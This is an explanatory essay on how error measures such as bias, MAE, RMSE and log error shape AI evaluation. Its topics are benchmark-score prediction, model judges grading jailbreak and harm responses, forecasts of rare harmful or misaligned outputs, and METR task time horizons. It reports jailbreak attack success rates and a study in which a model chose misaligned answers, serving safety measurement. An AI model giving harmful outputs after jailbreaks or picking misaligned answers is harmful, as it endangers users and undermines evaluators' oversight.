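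The errors of 4.83 for BenchPress and 9.2 for Amin's line are not directly comparable, because the first is a median that includes zeros and the second is an MAE. A median of 4.83 corresponds to an MAE of about 5.7 if the errors are normal and 7.0 if they follow a Laplace distribution. BenchPress also used five known scores, while Amin's line used one. With one known score, BenchPress's median error on new models was 9.20.

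BenchPress may depend less on having seen other models from the same developer. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all other models from the target model's developer, they found no clear change in error. This is weaker evidence than a full test on unseen developers, but it suggests that similar models from elsewhere can often substitute for the removed ones.

### Prediction intervals

A median doesn't show how far wrong a particular prediction might be, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos also calculate an interval around each one. A second model estimates the risk of each prediction from how much different prediction methods disagree and how many related scores are available. They divide each past error by its estimated risk and find the value that 90% of these ratios fall below. If that value is 3 and a new prediction has a risk of 4.5, its 90% interval is the predicted score plus or minus 13.5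 points.

The 90% intervals are 27 points wide, or about ±13.5, and the 95% intervals are about ±17.7. If the errors were normally distributed with the same median size, ±11.3 and ±13.5 would be enough, which fits the description of the errors as heavy-tailed. The risk estimates help to identify the better predictions. The fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated risk had a median error of 1.83 points.

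These results may be somewhat optimistic. Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided the test predictions into 30 groups and trained the risk model for each group on the other 29. But the groups come from repeated splits of the same 2,604 scores, so the risk model was often trained on errors for the same scores it was tested on. That isn't possible for a score nobody has published, because the error is unknown.

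In another test, they kept whole benchmarks apart when calculating the intervals. The 80% interval was typically 32 points wide with only five known scores on a benchmark, and 23 points wide with 20. Scores on a new benchmark that few developers have run are therefore especially hard to predict.

### Skipping a dangerous-capability test

Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model solves more than 50% of the tasks in a hacking test, and BenchPress predicts 40%. A typical 90% interval would run from 26.5% to 53.5%, which includes scores above the threshold, even though the threshold is more than twice the median error of 4.6 points away from the prediction. If errors are equally common in both directions, a developer who skipped 20 such tests should expect about one true score to lie above its interval.

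The median is a poor guide for this decision, and MAE and RMSE are only slightly better, because all three ignore the direction of the error. Predicting too high a score leads the developer to run an unnecessary test, while predicting too low a score could lead it to release a dangerous model without safeguards. A more useful figure would be how often BenchPress predicts a score below the threshold when the true score is above it.

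Safety scores may also be harder to predict than most. For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos identified the other benchmark whose scores correlated with it most strongly. The median of these correlations was 0.97. The lowest, 0.62, was for a general safety suite, and the typical error in predicting its scores from its closest match was 5.8 points. Some of the very high correlations are based on only five models, so even a correlation of 0.97 can be weaker evidence than it appears.

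The table also includes CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark based on 1,507 past software vulnerabilities. Models receive the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input or program that triggers it. CyberGym is not among the five benchmarks with the weakest correlations, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not discuss its prediction error separately. A developer would need to know that error before relying on a predicted CyberGym score.

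The strongest models are usually the main concern, and BenchPress identifies them less reliably than its overall ranking results suggest. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time, but it identified only 72% of the models in the true top tenth. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found a similar weakness at the frontier when estimating scores from a subset of questions.

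Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress cannot reliably predict scores for a model with no close match in the table, and that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails. Subramani and colleagues likewise do not intend their method to replace full evaluation before high-stakes deployments. Evaluators could sensibly use BenchPress to decide which dangerous-capability tests to run first, giving priority to those with a high predicted score or a wide interval.

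To justify skipping a test altogether, an evaluator would need evidence that large underestimates are rare on that particular benchmark. This evidence is hard to get because a benchmark needed only eight scored models to enter the table. Even if 30 independent predictions included no underestimate of more than 20 points, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such underestimates would be about 10%.

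## Language models as judges in place of people

Many tests ask for open-ended answers that a program can't check against an answer key, such as replies to requests for dangerous information. Human grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge. In the experiments in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a trusted reference label cost about 16 times as much as a judge's score.

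In this section, an error is a judge's score for one response minus the score people gave the same response. Averaging these errors with their signs gives the judge's bias, which is also the error in the tested model's overall score. MAE ignores the signs, so it can't show how much the positive and negative errors cancel out.

### Error on each response and error in the overall score

Suppose a judge labels responses as harmful or harmless and is right 90% of the time on both kinds. The harm rate it reports depends on how many responses really are harmful:

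| True harm rate | Harmless but flagged | Harmful but missed | Reported harm rate | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 10.8% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 18% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 82% | 0.10 |

The MAE is 0.10 and the RMSE is √0.10 in every row, so neither distinguishes between the rows. False alarms and misses cancel exactly when the true rate is 50%, but at 10% there are nine false alarms for every miss, because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones nine to one.

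Judging more responses doesn't help. With 10,000 responses, the 95% binomial interval around 18% runs from 17.2% to 18.8%, still well above 10%.

In general, let h be the true harm rate, s the share of harmful responses the judge flags (its sensitivity) and c the share of harmless responses it clears (its specificity). Then:

reported rate = s × h + (1 − c) × (1 − h)

If a judge has the same error rates on two models, the gap between their reported rates of harmful responses is s + c − 1 times the true gap, where s is the share of harmful responses it flags and c is the share of harmless responses it passes. A judge with s and c both at 90% would report true rates of 5% and 10% as 14% and 18%, which shrinks the gap but keeps the order. If it wrongly flagged 15% of the safer model's harmless responses rather than 10%, however, it would report 18.75% for that model and rank it as more harmful.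 *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's outputs do worse on other models.

### Safety judges checked against people

Two recent checks show that the share of labels a judge gets wrong reveals little about the error in its overall score. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that take audio input, compared its safety judge with people on 500 responses. They disagreed on 9.2% of them, but the judge called 45.2% unsafe, while people called 37.2% unsafe. *DART* (2026) tested a judge that looks for a kind of harm that training can introduce. That judge disagreed with people on 17.5% of 200 cases, almost twice as often, yet its overall rate was closer to theirs, at 48.5% compared with 51%.

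The *SARSteer* judge made 43 false alarms and three misses, while the *DART* judge made 15 false alarms and 20 misses. The *DART* judge's bias of −2.5 points was measured on only 200 cases, so its 95% margin is about 6 points and the true bias could still be sizeable. The *SARSteer* judge's bias of 8 points has a margin of under 3 points.

*SARSteer* concludes that its reported attack success rates are upper bounds on the true ones. This is correct if the judge's error rates also apply to these results and the true rate is below about 89%, where false alarms and misses would cancel out. But the overstatement can be much larger than 8 points. At a true rate of 5%, the rate measured with the same judge would be about 18%.

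Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, three judges missed more violations than they wrongly flagged. Under one prompt, one of them missed about twenty violations for each one it wrongly flagged. Another judge consistently wrongly flagged more violations than it missed.

An older study, from 2024, reports bias and MAE side by side. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared nine automated judges with people on 1,361 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Five people rated each response, and their median, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, served as the true score. These are six of the nine:

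| Judge | Bias | MAE | MAE on responses people rated above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| PAIR | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.224 |
| OpenAI moderation API | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 |
| HarmBench | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

The rubric version of StrongREJECT scores a refusal as 0 and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the answer is. Most older judges gave credit for any answer that wasn't a refusal, including useless ones, so they exaggerated how well jailbreaks work.

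PAIR and the moderation API have nearly the same MAE but almost opposite biases. The published averages imply that people rated about 76% of the responses completely harmless and that the average human score was between 0.18 and 0.24. A judge that scored every response 0 would have an MAE equal to that average, so the API's MAE of 0.197 is about what one could get without reading the responses. The API does much worse on the harmful responses, where its MAE is 0.761.

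### Subtracting false positives and rescaling

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the reported rate can be run backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from a 1978 method for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

corrected rate = (reported rate − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

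For the 90% judge, a reported 18% becomes (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80 = 10%, and a reported 50% stays at 50%. A reported 20% from the *SARSteer* judge on a new test would become about 7%, and a reported 10% would become −4%, which Lee and colleagues would set to zero.

In practice, an evaluator has to estimate s and c from responses that both people and the judge have labelled. With N judged responses, and a labelled sample of n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless ones, the standard error of the corrected rate h is approximately:

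√( r(1 − r)/N + (1 − h)² × c(1 − c)/n₀ + h² × s(1 − s)/n₁ ) / (s + c − 1)

where r is the reported rate. Take 1,000 judged responses, a reported rate of 18%, and 100 labelled responses of each kind, with the judge right on 90 of each. The standard error is 3.7 points. The interval Lee and colleagues recommend also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, a common repair for small samples, and runs from about 1% to 16%.

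The interval is wide, although the result looked precise before correction. More than 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, because most of the responses are harmless. Labelling more harmless responses and fewer harmful ones therefore helps. With 164 harmless and 36 harmful responses, close to the split their method recommends, the standard error falls to 3.1 points.

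In simulations with a judge that flagged 90% of positives and cleared 70% of negatives, the ordinary interval almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval, though wide, did so about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

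### When human labels alone do better

Correcting a judge requires human labels, which an evaluator could instead use to estimate the harm rate directly. With 200 labels on randomly chosen responses and a true rate of 10%, the direct estimate would have a 95% margin of error of 4.2 points. The corrected judge has a margin of 5.2 points with the same 200 labels, even if it grades an unlimited number of further responses.

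For a judge that is right with probability q on both kinds of response, Lee and colleagues show that the correction beats human labels alone, in large samples, only when:

h(1 − h) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

At q = 0.9, this means a true rate between 17% and 83%. A judge that is right less than about 85% of the time never qualifies. The judge has to be right 93% of the time at a true rate of 10%, and 99% of the time at a true rate of 1%. For rare harms, the judge's error rate must therefore be about as low as the harm rate itself.

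Current judges seem to fall short of this on preference data. In the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Lee and colleagues report that no judge they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though the stronger ones came closer.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction uses the same labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over the unlabelled responses and subtracts its average error on the labelled ones. If the 90% judge reports 18% and its labels run 8 points too high on the labelled sample, the estimate is 10%. With N judged responses and n labelled ones, its variance is:

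Var(judge score)/N + Var(human − judge)/n

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes/no labels this estimate has a lower large-sample variance than the correction that Lee and colleagues use. They also study a tuned version, which starts from the human average on the labelled sample and adds:

λ × (judge's average on unlabelled responses − judge's average on labelled responses)

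Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how strongly the judge's labels correlate with people's. For the 90% judge, it is about 0.5 at a true rate of 10% and 0.8 at a true rate of 50%.

These are the 95% margins in percentage points for the 90% judge, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and so many judged responses that the term with N disappears:

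| Method | True rate 10% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 | ±6.9 |
| Subtract false positives and rescale | ±5.2 | ±5.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.2 | ±4.4 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±3.2 | ±4.2 |

The tuned version is the best choice in both columns. At a 10% harm rate, matching it with human labels alone would take about 330 labels, so the judge saves roughly 130 labels, which is useful but far from enough to replace people.

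### Labelled samples that don't match the test

Prediction-powered inference can give the wrong rate if the labelled sample has a different mix of harmful and harmless responses from the test. Evaluators often build labelled sets with equal numbers of each. On such a set the 90% judge has an average error of zero, so prediction-powered inference would subtract nothing and leave the estimate at 18% for a model whose true rate is 10%. The correction that uses s and c would still give 10%, because neither depends on how common harmful responses are.

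*Causal Judge Evaluation* confirmed this advantage in an experiment that changed the mix. The correction based on error rates had an average bias below 0.007 in absolute value, while the paper's own method, which is otherwise more precise, was off by as much as 0.14 in either direction.

But the correction assumes that the judge detects harmful responses at the same rate in the test as in the labelled sample. This is doubtful when the kind of harm changes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance, and better at spotting explicit content such as violence. An evaluator who measured s on violent content would therefore overestimate it for financial advice. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups of responses, such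 as long and short ones, but this requires more labels. Labelling a random sample of the tested model's own responses is safer and also suits the tuned method.

### Graded scores and squared error

Prediction-powered inference works equally well for graded scores, where the choice between MAE and RMSE matters. The number of labels needed depends on Var(human − judge), which equals the MSE minus the squared bias. MAE doesn't appear in the formula. This holds for independent errors from any distribution with finite variance, because the correction subtracts the mean error.

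Consider three judges scoring harm from 0 to 1, each with an MAE of 0.10:

| Judge | RMSE | Bias | 95% margin from 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by 0.1, equally often too high and too low | 0.10 | 0 | ±0.014 |
| Exact on 90%, off by 1 on 10%, equally often each way | 0.32 | 0 | ±0.044 |
| Always 0.1 too high | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The judge that is occasionally off by 1 needs ten times as many labels as the one that is always slightly off. The judge that is always too high looks worst if nobody corrects it, but a single label is enough to correct it completely. RMSE alone doesn't distinguish this judge from the one whose errors cancel, so an evaluator planning a correction also needs to know the bias.

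A judge's bias and MAE, even together, do not determine its MSE. For StrongREJECT's rubric judge, the published bias of 0.012 and MAE of 0.077 are compatible with an MSE anywhere from about 0.006 to 0.077. Getting the average score to within ±0.02 could therefore take anywhere from about 60 human labels to more than 700.

The variance formula still holds for heavy-tailed errors on a bounded scale, but the interval is less reliable because the evaluator has to estimate the variance from the labelled sample. With 200 labels, the width of the interval is uncertain by about 5% for normal errors and 25% for errors with a kurtosis of 50. The sample can also miss the large errors entirely, which is why the bootstrap failed on heavy-tailed errors.

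Suppose a judge agrees exactly with people except on one response in 500, where it gives 0 to a fully harmful answer written in code. If the true harm rate is 0.4%, the judge misses half the harm. A labelled sample of 200 has a 67% chance of containing none of the missed answers, in which case the correction changes nothing and appears perfectly precise.

### MAE on a three-point scale

Studies choose between the measures for different reasons. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) introduced POLLUX, a Russian-language benchmark where experts rate most qualities of a text 0, 1 or 2. They considered classification measures such as precision and recall, but some of their judges output decimals, so they chose MAE as a single measure that would work for every judge and that readers could interpret in points. MAE counts a two-point error the same as two one-point errors,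 while squared error counts it the same as four.

The POLLUX results include a case where the judge with the smaller MAE had the larger bias. On unfamiliar tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an MAE of 0.34 as a judge, and the 32-billion-parameter judge trained for POLLUX had an MAE of 0.48. But GPT-4o's average score was 1.68, which was 0.28 above the experts' average of 1.40, while the POLLUX judge's average was 1.18, which was 0.22 below it.

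This may be partly because Martynov and colleagues measured MAE for these judges against the experts' most common rating, while the overall score averages all the ratings. If three experts give 2, 2 and 1, a judge that gives 2 has no error by their MAE but is 0.33 above the experts' average.

GPT-4o's bias also varied enough between models to change the ranking. Its scores exceeded the experts' average by 0.17 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 0.46 for the Russian model T-pro. GPT-4o ranked T-pro first of the seven models, while the experts ranked it sixth. Subtracting the same amount from every model's score would leave GPT-4o's ranking unchanged, so each model needs its own labelled sample.

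### RMSE for text quality, MAE by range for digital twins

In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) trained five small language models to predict how people would rate German summaries and translations on a scale from 0 to 6. They selected their models mainly by RMSE because they wanted large errors to count for more. Squared error is a natural choice here because the target was the average rating from 10 to 20 people for each text.

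It made no difference to the winners, which would have been the same by MAE. Among the translation models, the three weakest came out in exactly the opposite order:

| Model | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| gelectra-large | 0.985 | 0.835 |
| gbert-large | 1.093 | 0.922 |
| bert-base-german-cased | 1.138 | 0.950 |
| bert-base-german-uncased | 1.145 | 0.948 |
| gbert-base | 1.154 | 0.940 |

The three are within 1.5% of each other by either measure, and there are only 106 texts, so neither ranking means much. The RMSEs are averages over seven test groups of about 15 texts each, which makes them a percent or two too low, but this should affect all five models about equally.

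In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) chose MAE over RMSE. They gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. They report MAE separately for people in the lowest quarter, middle half and highest quarter of each trait, and argue that this already covers the extreme cases RMSE is meant to capture.

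On openness, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 had an MAE of 0.50, better than the 0.68 from drawing scores at random from a large population sample. Its MAE was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. This split is more informative here than RMSE, which would have been at least 0.6. A reader could suspect from that RMSE that the errors were uneven, but couldn't tell whose scores were wrong. The overall MAE of 0.50 also wasn't evidence that GPT-4 could judge individuals, since two smaller models reached 0.47 without seeing any posts.

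RMSE is still useful after the split, because an MAE of 1.1 in the lowest quarter could mean that GPT-4 missed everyone by about a point, or that it was nearly right about most people and badly wrong about a few. Each outer quarter also contains only about 31 people. Di Cursi and colleagues repeated each main experiment five times, but this didn't add any people to the sample.

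## Forecasting rare harmful outputs and task time horizons

Judges usually score responses on a narrow scale, such as 0 to 1, but two quantities that AI forecasters care about vary far more. The probability of a harmful answer can be one in ten for one query and one in a billion for another. The tasks in a widely used test of AI agents take people from one second to more than 20 hours.

In this section, an error is the difference between a forecast and the value measured later. Analysts can calculate it from the raw numbers or their logarithms.

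### Raw errors and errors in logarithms

Suppose a forecaster estimates the probabilities of two harms, one rare and one common:

| Harm | Forecast | True value | Raw error | Error in log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.00001 | 0.001 | −0.00099 | −2.00 |
| Common | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

The forecast for the rare harm is a hundred times too low, while the forecast for the common harm is nearly right. Yet the raw error is 20 times larger for the common harm, which contributes 95% of the total absolute error and 99.8% of the total squared error, so the choice between RMSE and MAE barely matters. On a logarithmic scale, the error is 25 times larger for the rare harm.

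A forecast with an error of 1 in log₁₀ is off by a factor of ten. Raising 10 to the power of the average absolute log error converts it back into a factor, so an average of 1.7 means forecasts are typically off by a factor of about 50.

Raw errors are still useful when the number of harmful outputs matters. Over a million queries, the forecast for the rare harm misses 990 harmful outputs and the forecast for the common harm misses 20,000. If all these outputs do equal damage, the error in the common-harm forecast matters more. Log errors are better for judging whether someone can forecast rare harms, because a forecast of zero for every rare harm would have tiny raw errors. Its log error would not be finite, since zero has no logarithm. Hodson noted the same limitation for rivers that run dry.

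### The forecast that each error rewards

Forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error, because the expected squared error of a forecast f is the variance of the quantity plus (mean − f)². Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error. Raising f slightly increases the error for every outcome below f and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above, so the two effects cancel when half the probability lies on each side.

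For a symmetric distribution, the mean and the median are the same. They differ for a lognormal quantity, whose logarithm is normally distributed. If the natural logarithm has standard deviation s, the mean is e^(s²/2) times the median. With s = 1 that is 1.65. These are the expected errors when the median is 1:

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | RMSE of natural logs | MAE of natural logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
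| Median, 1 | 2.26 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean, 1.65 | 2.16 | 1.26 | 1.12 | 0.90 |

Only the RMSE of the raw values is minimized by forecasting the mean. Taking logarithms doesn't change which outcomes lie above or below a forecast, so mean absolute log error is still minimized by forecasting the median. Mean squared log error is minimized by forecasting the geometric mean, which equals the median for a lognormal quantity.

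The gap between mean and median grows quickly with uncertainty. If a forecaster's standard deviation is a factor of ten (s = 2.3), the mean is 14 times the median and lies above 87% of possible outcomes. The mean is still the right number for estimating the expected count of harmful outputs. A developer who multiplied the median rate by the number of queries would underestimate that count by a factor of 14.

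### Why the largest risk grows with the number of queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a harmful output. The paper uses a small test to forecast the largest elicitation probability among the many queries a model will receive after release.

Let Q(n) be the risk level that only one query in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries typically contains about one query above Q(1,000). A deployment with 100,000 queries typically contains about one above Q(100,000), which is higher unless the distribution has reached its upper limit. The largest risk therefore tends to rise with the number of queries, even if the model and the kind of query stay the same.

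The average risk of a harmful output does not show how high the risk is on the worst query. Suppose model A has a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm on every query, while model B always produces harm on one query in 100,000 and never on the rest. Both have the same average risk. In a random sample of 100,000 queries, the highest probability of harm on any query is still 0.00001 for A, but for B there is a 63% chance that it is 1. Anyone who finds one of B's dangerous queries can get the harmful output every time by repeating it.

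Average errors don't show the difference either. Someone who forecast 0.00001 for every query to model B would have an MAE of 0.00002 and an RMSE of 0.003, despite being almost completely wrong about the query that matters.

### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

The method of Jones and colleagues converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

It assumes that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises:

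log(share above the score) = a × score + b

Fitting the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test gives a and b. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives a forecast of Q(n) for any n. The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution, and the Gumbel type has a tail of this form.

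In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies log p by the same fraction. Suppose a test shows that one query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 4.5 and then 3.4, so the forecast probability for 100,000 queries is about 0.0004, roughly 400 times the value for 1,000 queries.

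Small measurement errors grow as the forecast extends to more queries. If the measured level at 1,000 queries had been 10⁻⁶·⁵, about three times too low, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be eight times too low. Even a forecast made with the exact Q(n) would have some error, because the largest of n draws is random. In this example, one standard deviation of that randomness changes the largest probability by a factor of three or four.

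The method fails completely for Model B. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the dangerous query, and its existence cannot be inferred from the other queries. The extrapolation works only if risk rises smoothly from moderately risky queries to the riskiest ones.

### A typical miss of fiftyfold

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four models and 19 dangerous substances, using tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the largest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared it with a lognormal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores rather than a line to the top ten. They also forecast behavior frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers every query once. In a separate experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose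 between a misaligned and a harmless answer to multiple-choice questions. For this experiment, they varied the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, instead of the query.

| Quantity | Log₁₀ error, top-ten fit | As a factor | Log₁₀ error, lognormal | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest risk, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 47 | 2.4 | 235 |
| Behavior frequency, dangerous substances | 0.80 | 6 | 3.7 | 4,500 |
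| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 19 | 2.5 | 330 |
| Largest risk, misaligned answers | 0.06 | 1.1 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned answers | 1.05 | 11 | 4.1 | 13,000 |

The top-ten fit has the lower error in every row, and its error falls more when the test is larger. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced its typical miss on the largest substance risk from a factor of about 100 to 22, while the baseline's fell only from about 260 to 210.

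Jones and colleagues also report absolute errors, because these show misses on large probabilities while log errors show misses on small ones. For the largest risk, the average absolute errors were below 0.02 for dangerous substances and 0.05 for misaligned answers, so the substance forecasts look better. On the log scale, however, the substance forecasts were far worse, off by a factor of 47, compared with 1.1 for misaligned answers. Most of the substance probabilities were so small that almost any low forecast would have had a small absolute error.

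Taking logarithms does not remove heavy tails. The largest-risk forecasts for substances were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but their average log error was 1.7. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500. If the log errors were normally distributed with the same average size, only about 37% of the forecasts would have been within a factor of ten. The choice between RMSE and MAE therefore still matters on the log scale, where the RMSE would be at least 2.0, compared with an MAE of 1.7.

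Underestimating a risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The top-ten fit underestimated the largest substance risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This is a strong argument for the top-ten fit, even though it tends to overestimate.

The number of separate forecasts was small relative to the number of queries. Each substance had about 100,000 queries, enough for only one test and one deployment of 50,000 or more. With 19 substances and four models, an average for one of these larger deployments includes at most 76 forecasts, and their errors may be related.

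Real deployments can also involve billions of queries, far beyond the range Jones and colleagues could check. They assume that users send the same kinds of queries as the test contains, but this assumption may fail if people adapt to the model. Estimating small probabilities by sampling also requires many samples. By the zero-failure bound, 100 harmless answers to a query show only that its elicitation probability is probably below 3%.

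### How METR measures a time horizon

The research nonprofit METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent has a predicted 50% chance of success. The agent may finish much faster than the expert.

METR first measures how long skilled people take on each task, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. This is the average on a log scale, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours instead of 2.5. METR (2026) modelled the variation between individual attempts as lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.78, which would put the ordinary mean of many attempts about 36% above the geometric mean. Using the ordinary mean would therefore increase the estimated length of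 every long task, and the time horizons with it.

The agent then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the agent succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks and 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.2 hours. Only the ratio t/h matters, so lengthening a task from four minutes to eight reduces the odds of success by the same proportion as lengthening it from four hours to eight.

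Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this assumption doesn't hold everywhere. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Log errors are fairer than raw errors here, but equal log errors don't always mean equal differences in ability.

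The fitted curve also depends on the error measure. METR fits it by maximum likelihood, which heavily penalizes failures on tasks where the curve predicts near-certain success. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds ten times as much to the loss as one on a task at 50%, compared with four times as much under squared error. An agent's occasional failures on very easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better.

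### Intervals of a factor of two or more

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts. The intervals often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate because few of the tasks were long enough to show where the agent would start to fail. METR (2026) had already narrowed its intervals in January by increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

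These intervals do not account for error in the human times. METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without usable human times, and by its own analysis about one in five of these estimates is off by more than a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, included the uncertainty in human times and found that the intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

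The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. On a log scale, multiplying every horizon by 2.3 shifts the trend line up without changing its slope. However, an error that grew with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's better testers took on the harder tasks, which is one possible cause of such an error.

### Turning an error in horizon into an error in date

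METR's November 2026 update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. If growth is steady, an error in the horizon becomes an error in the date on which AI reaches a given level:

error in date = doubling time × log₂(forecast horizon / true horizon)

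A twofold error is one doubling, or 3.6 months. The same formula converts the other uncertainties:

| Source of uncertainty | Factor | Error in date |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of curve, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 months |
| Typical 95% interval, each direction | 2 | 3.6 months |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 | 4.3 months |
| Upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | 8.9 months |

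A large error in the horizon can therefore correspond to a modest error in the date. But this assumes that the forecaster knows the doubling time, which was about seven months from 2019 to 2025. On a log scale, an error in the starting level stays the same size over time, but the error caused by a wrong doubling time grows. Over one year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by 10. Over two years, the factors are 11 and about 100.

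### Forecasts checked against later measurements

Few forecasts of time horizons are old enough to check. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed over 100 hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back at a scenario of very fast progress in which the horizon might have reached eight hours by August 2025. METR measured the horizon of GPT-5, released that month, at about 2.3 hours.

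One more case is a simple extrapolation in which a horizon of one hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months, would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. The table uses METR's 27 hours as the outcome for 2026, although that figure comes from new tasks and the year is not quite over. It treats Cotra's "over 100" as 100.

| Forecast | Forecast horizon | Measured | Raw error | Error in doublings |
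|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend, for November 2026 | 7.2 hours | 27 hours | −20 hours | −1.9 |
| Fast scenario, for August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours | +6 hours | +1.8 |
| Cotra in January, for end of 2026 | 24 hours | 27 hours | −3 hours | −0.2 |
| Cotra in March, for end of 2026 | 100 hours | 27 hours | +73 hours | +1.9 |

The seven-month trend and Cotra's March guess both missed by a factor of 3.7, the trend too low and the guess too high. Measured in hours, the March guess's error is almost four times as large, and it accounts for 72% of the total absolute error and 93% of the total squared error. Raw errors on such quantities generally have this problem, because a forecast here can be too low by at most 27 hours but too high by any amount.

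Across the four rows, the raw errors have an MAE of 25 hours and an RMSE of 38 hours. The log errors have an MAE of 1.4 doublings and an RMSE of 1.6. One forecast accounts for most of the raw error, but the log errors show that three of the four forecasts missed by similar factors.

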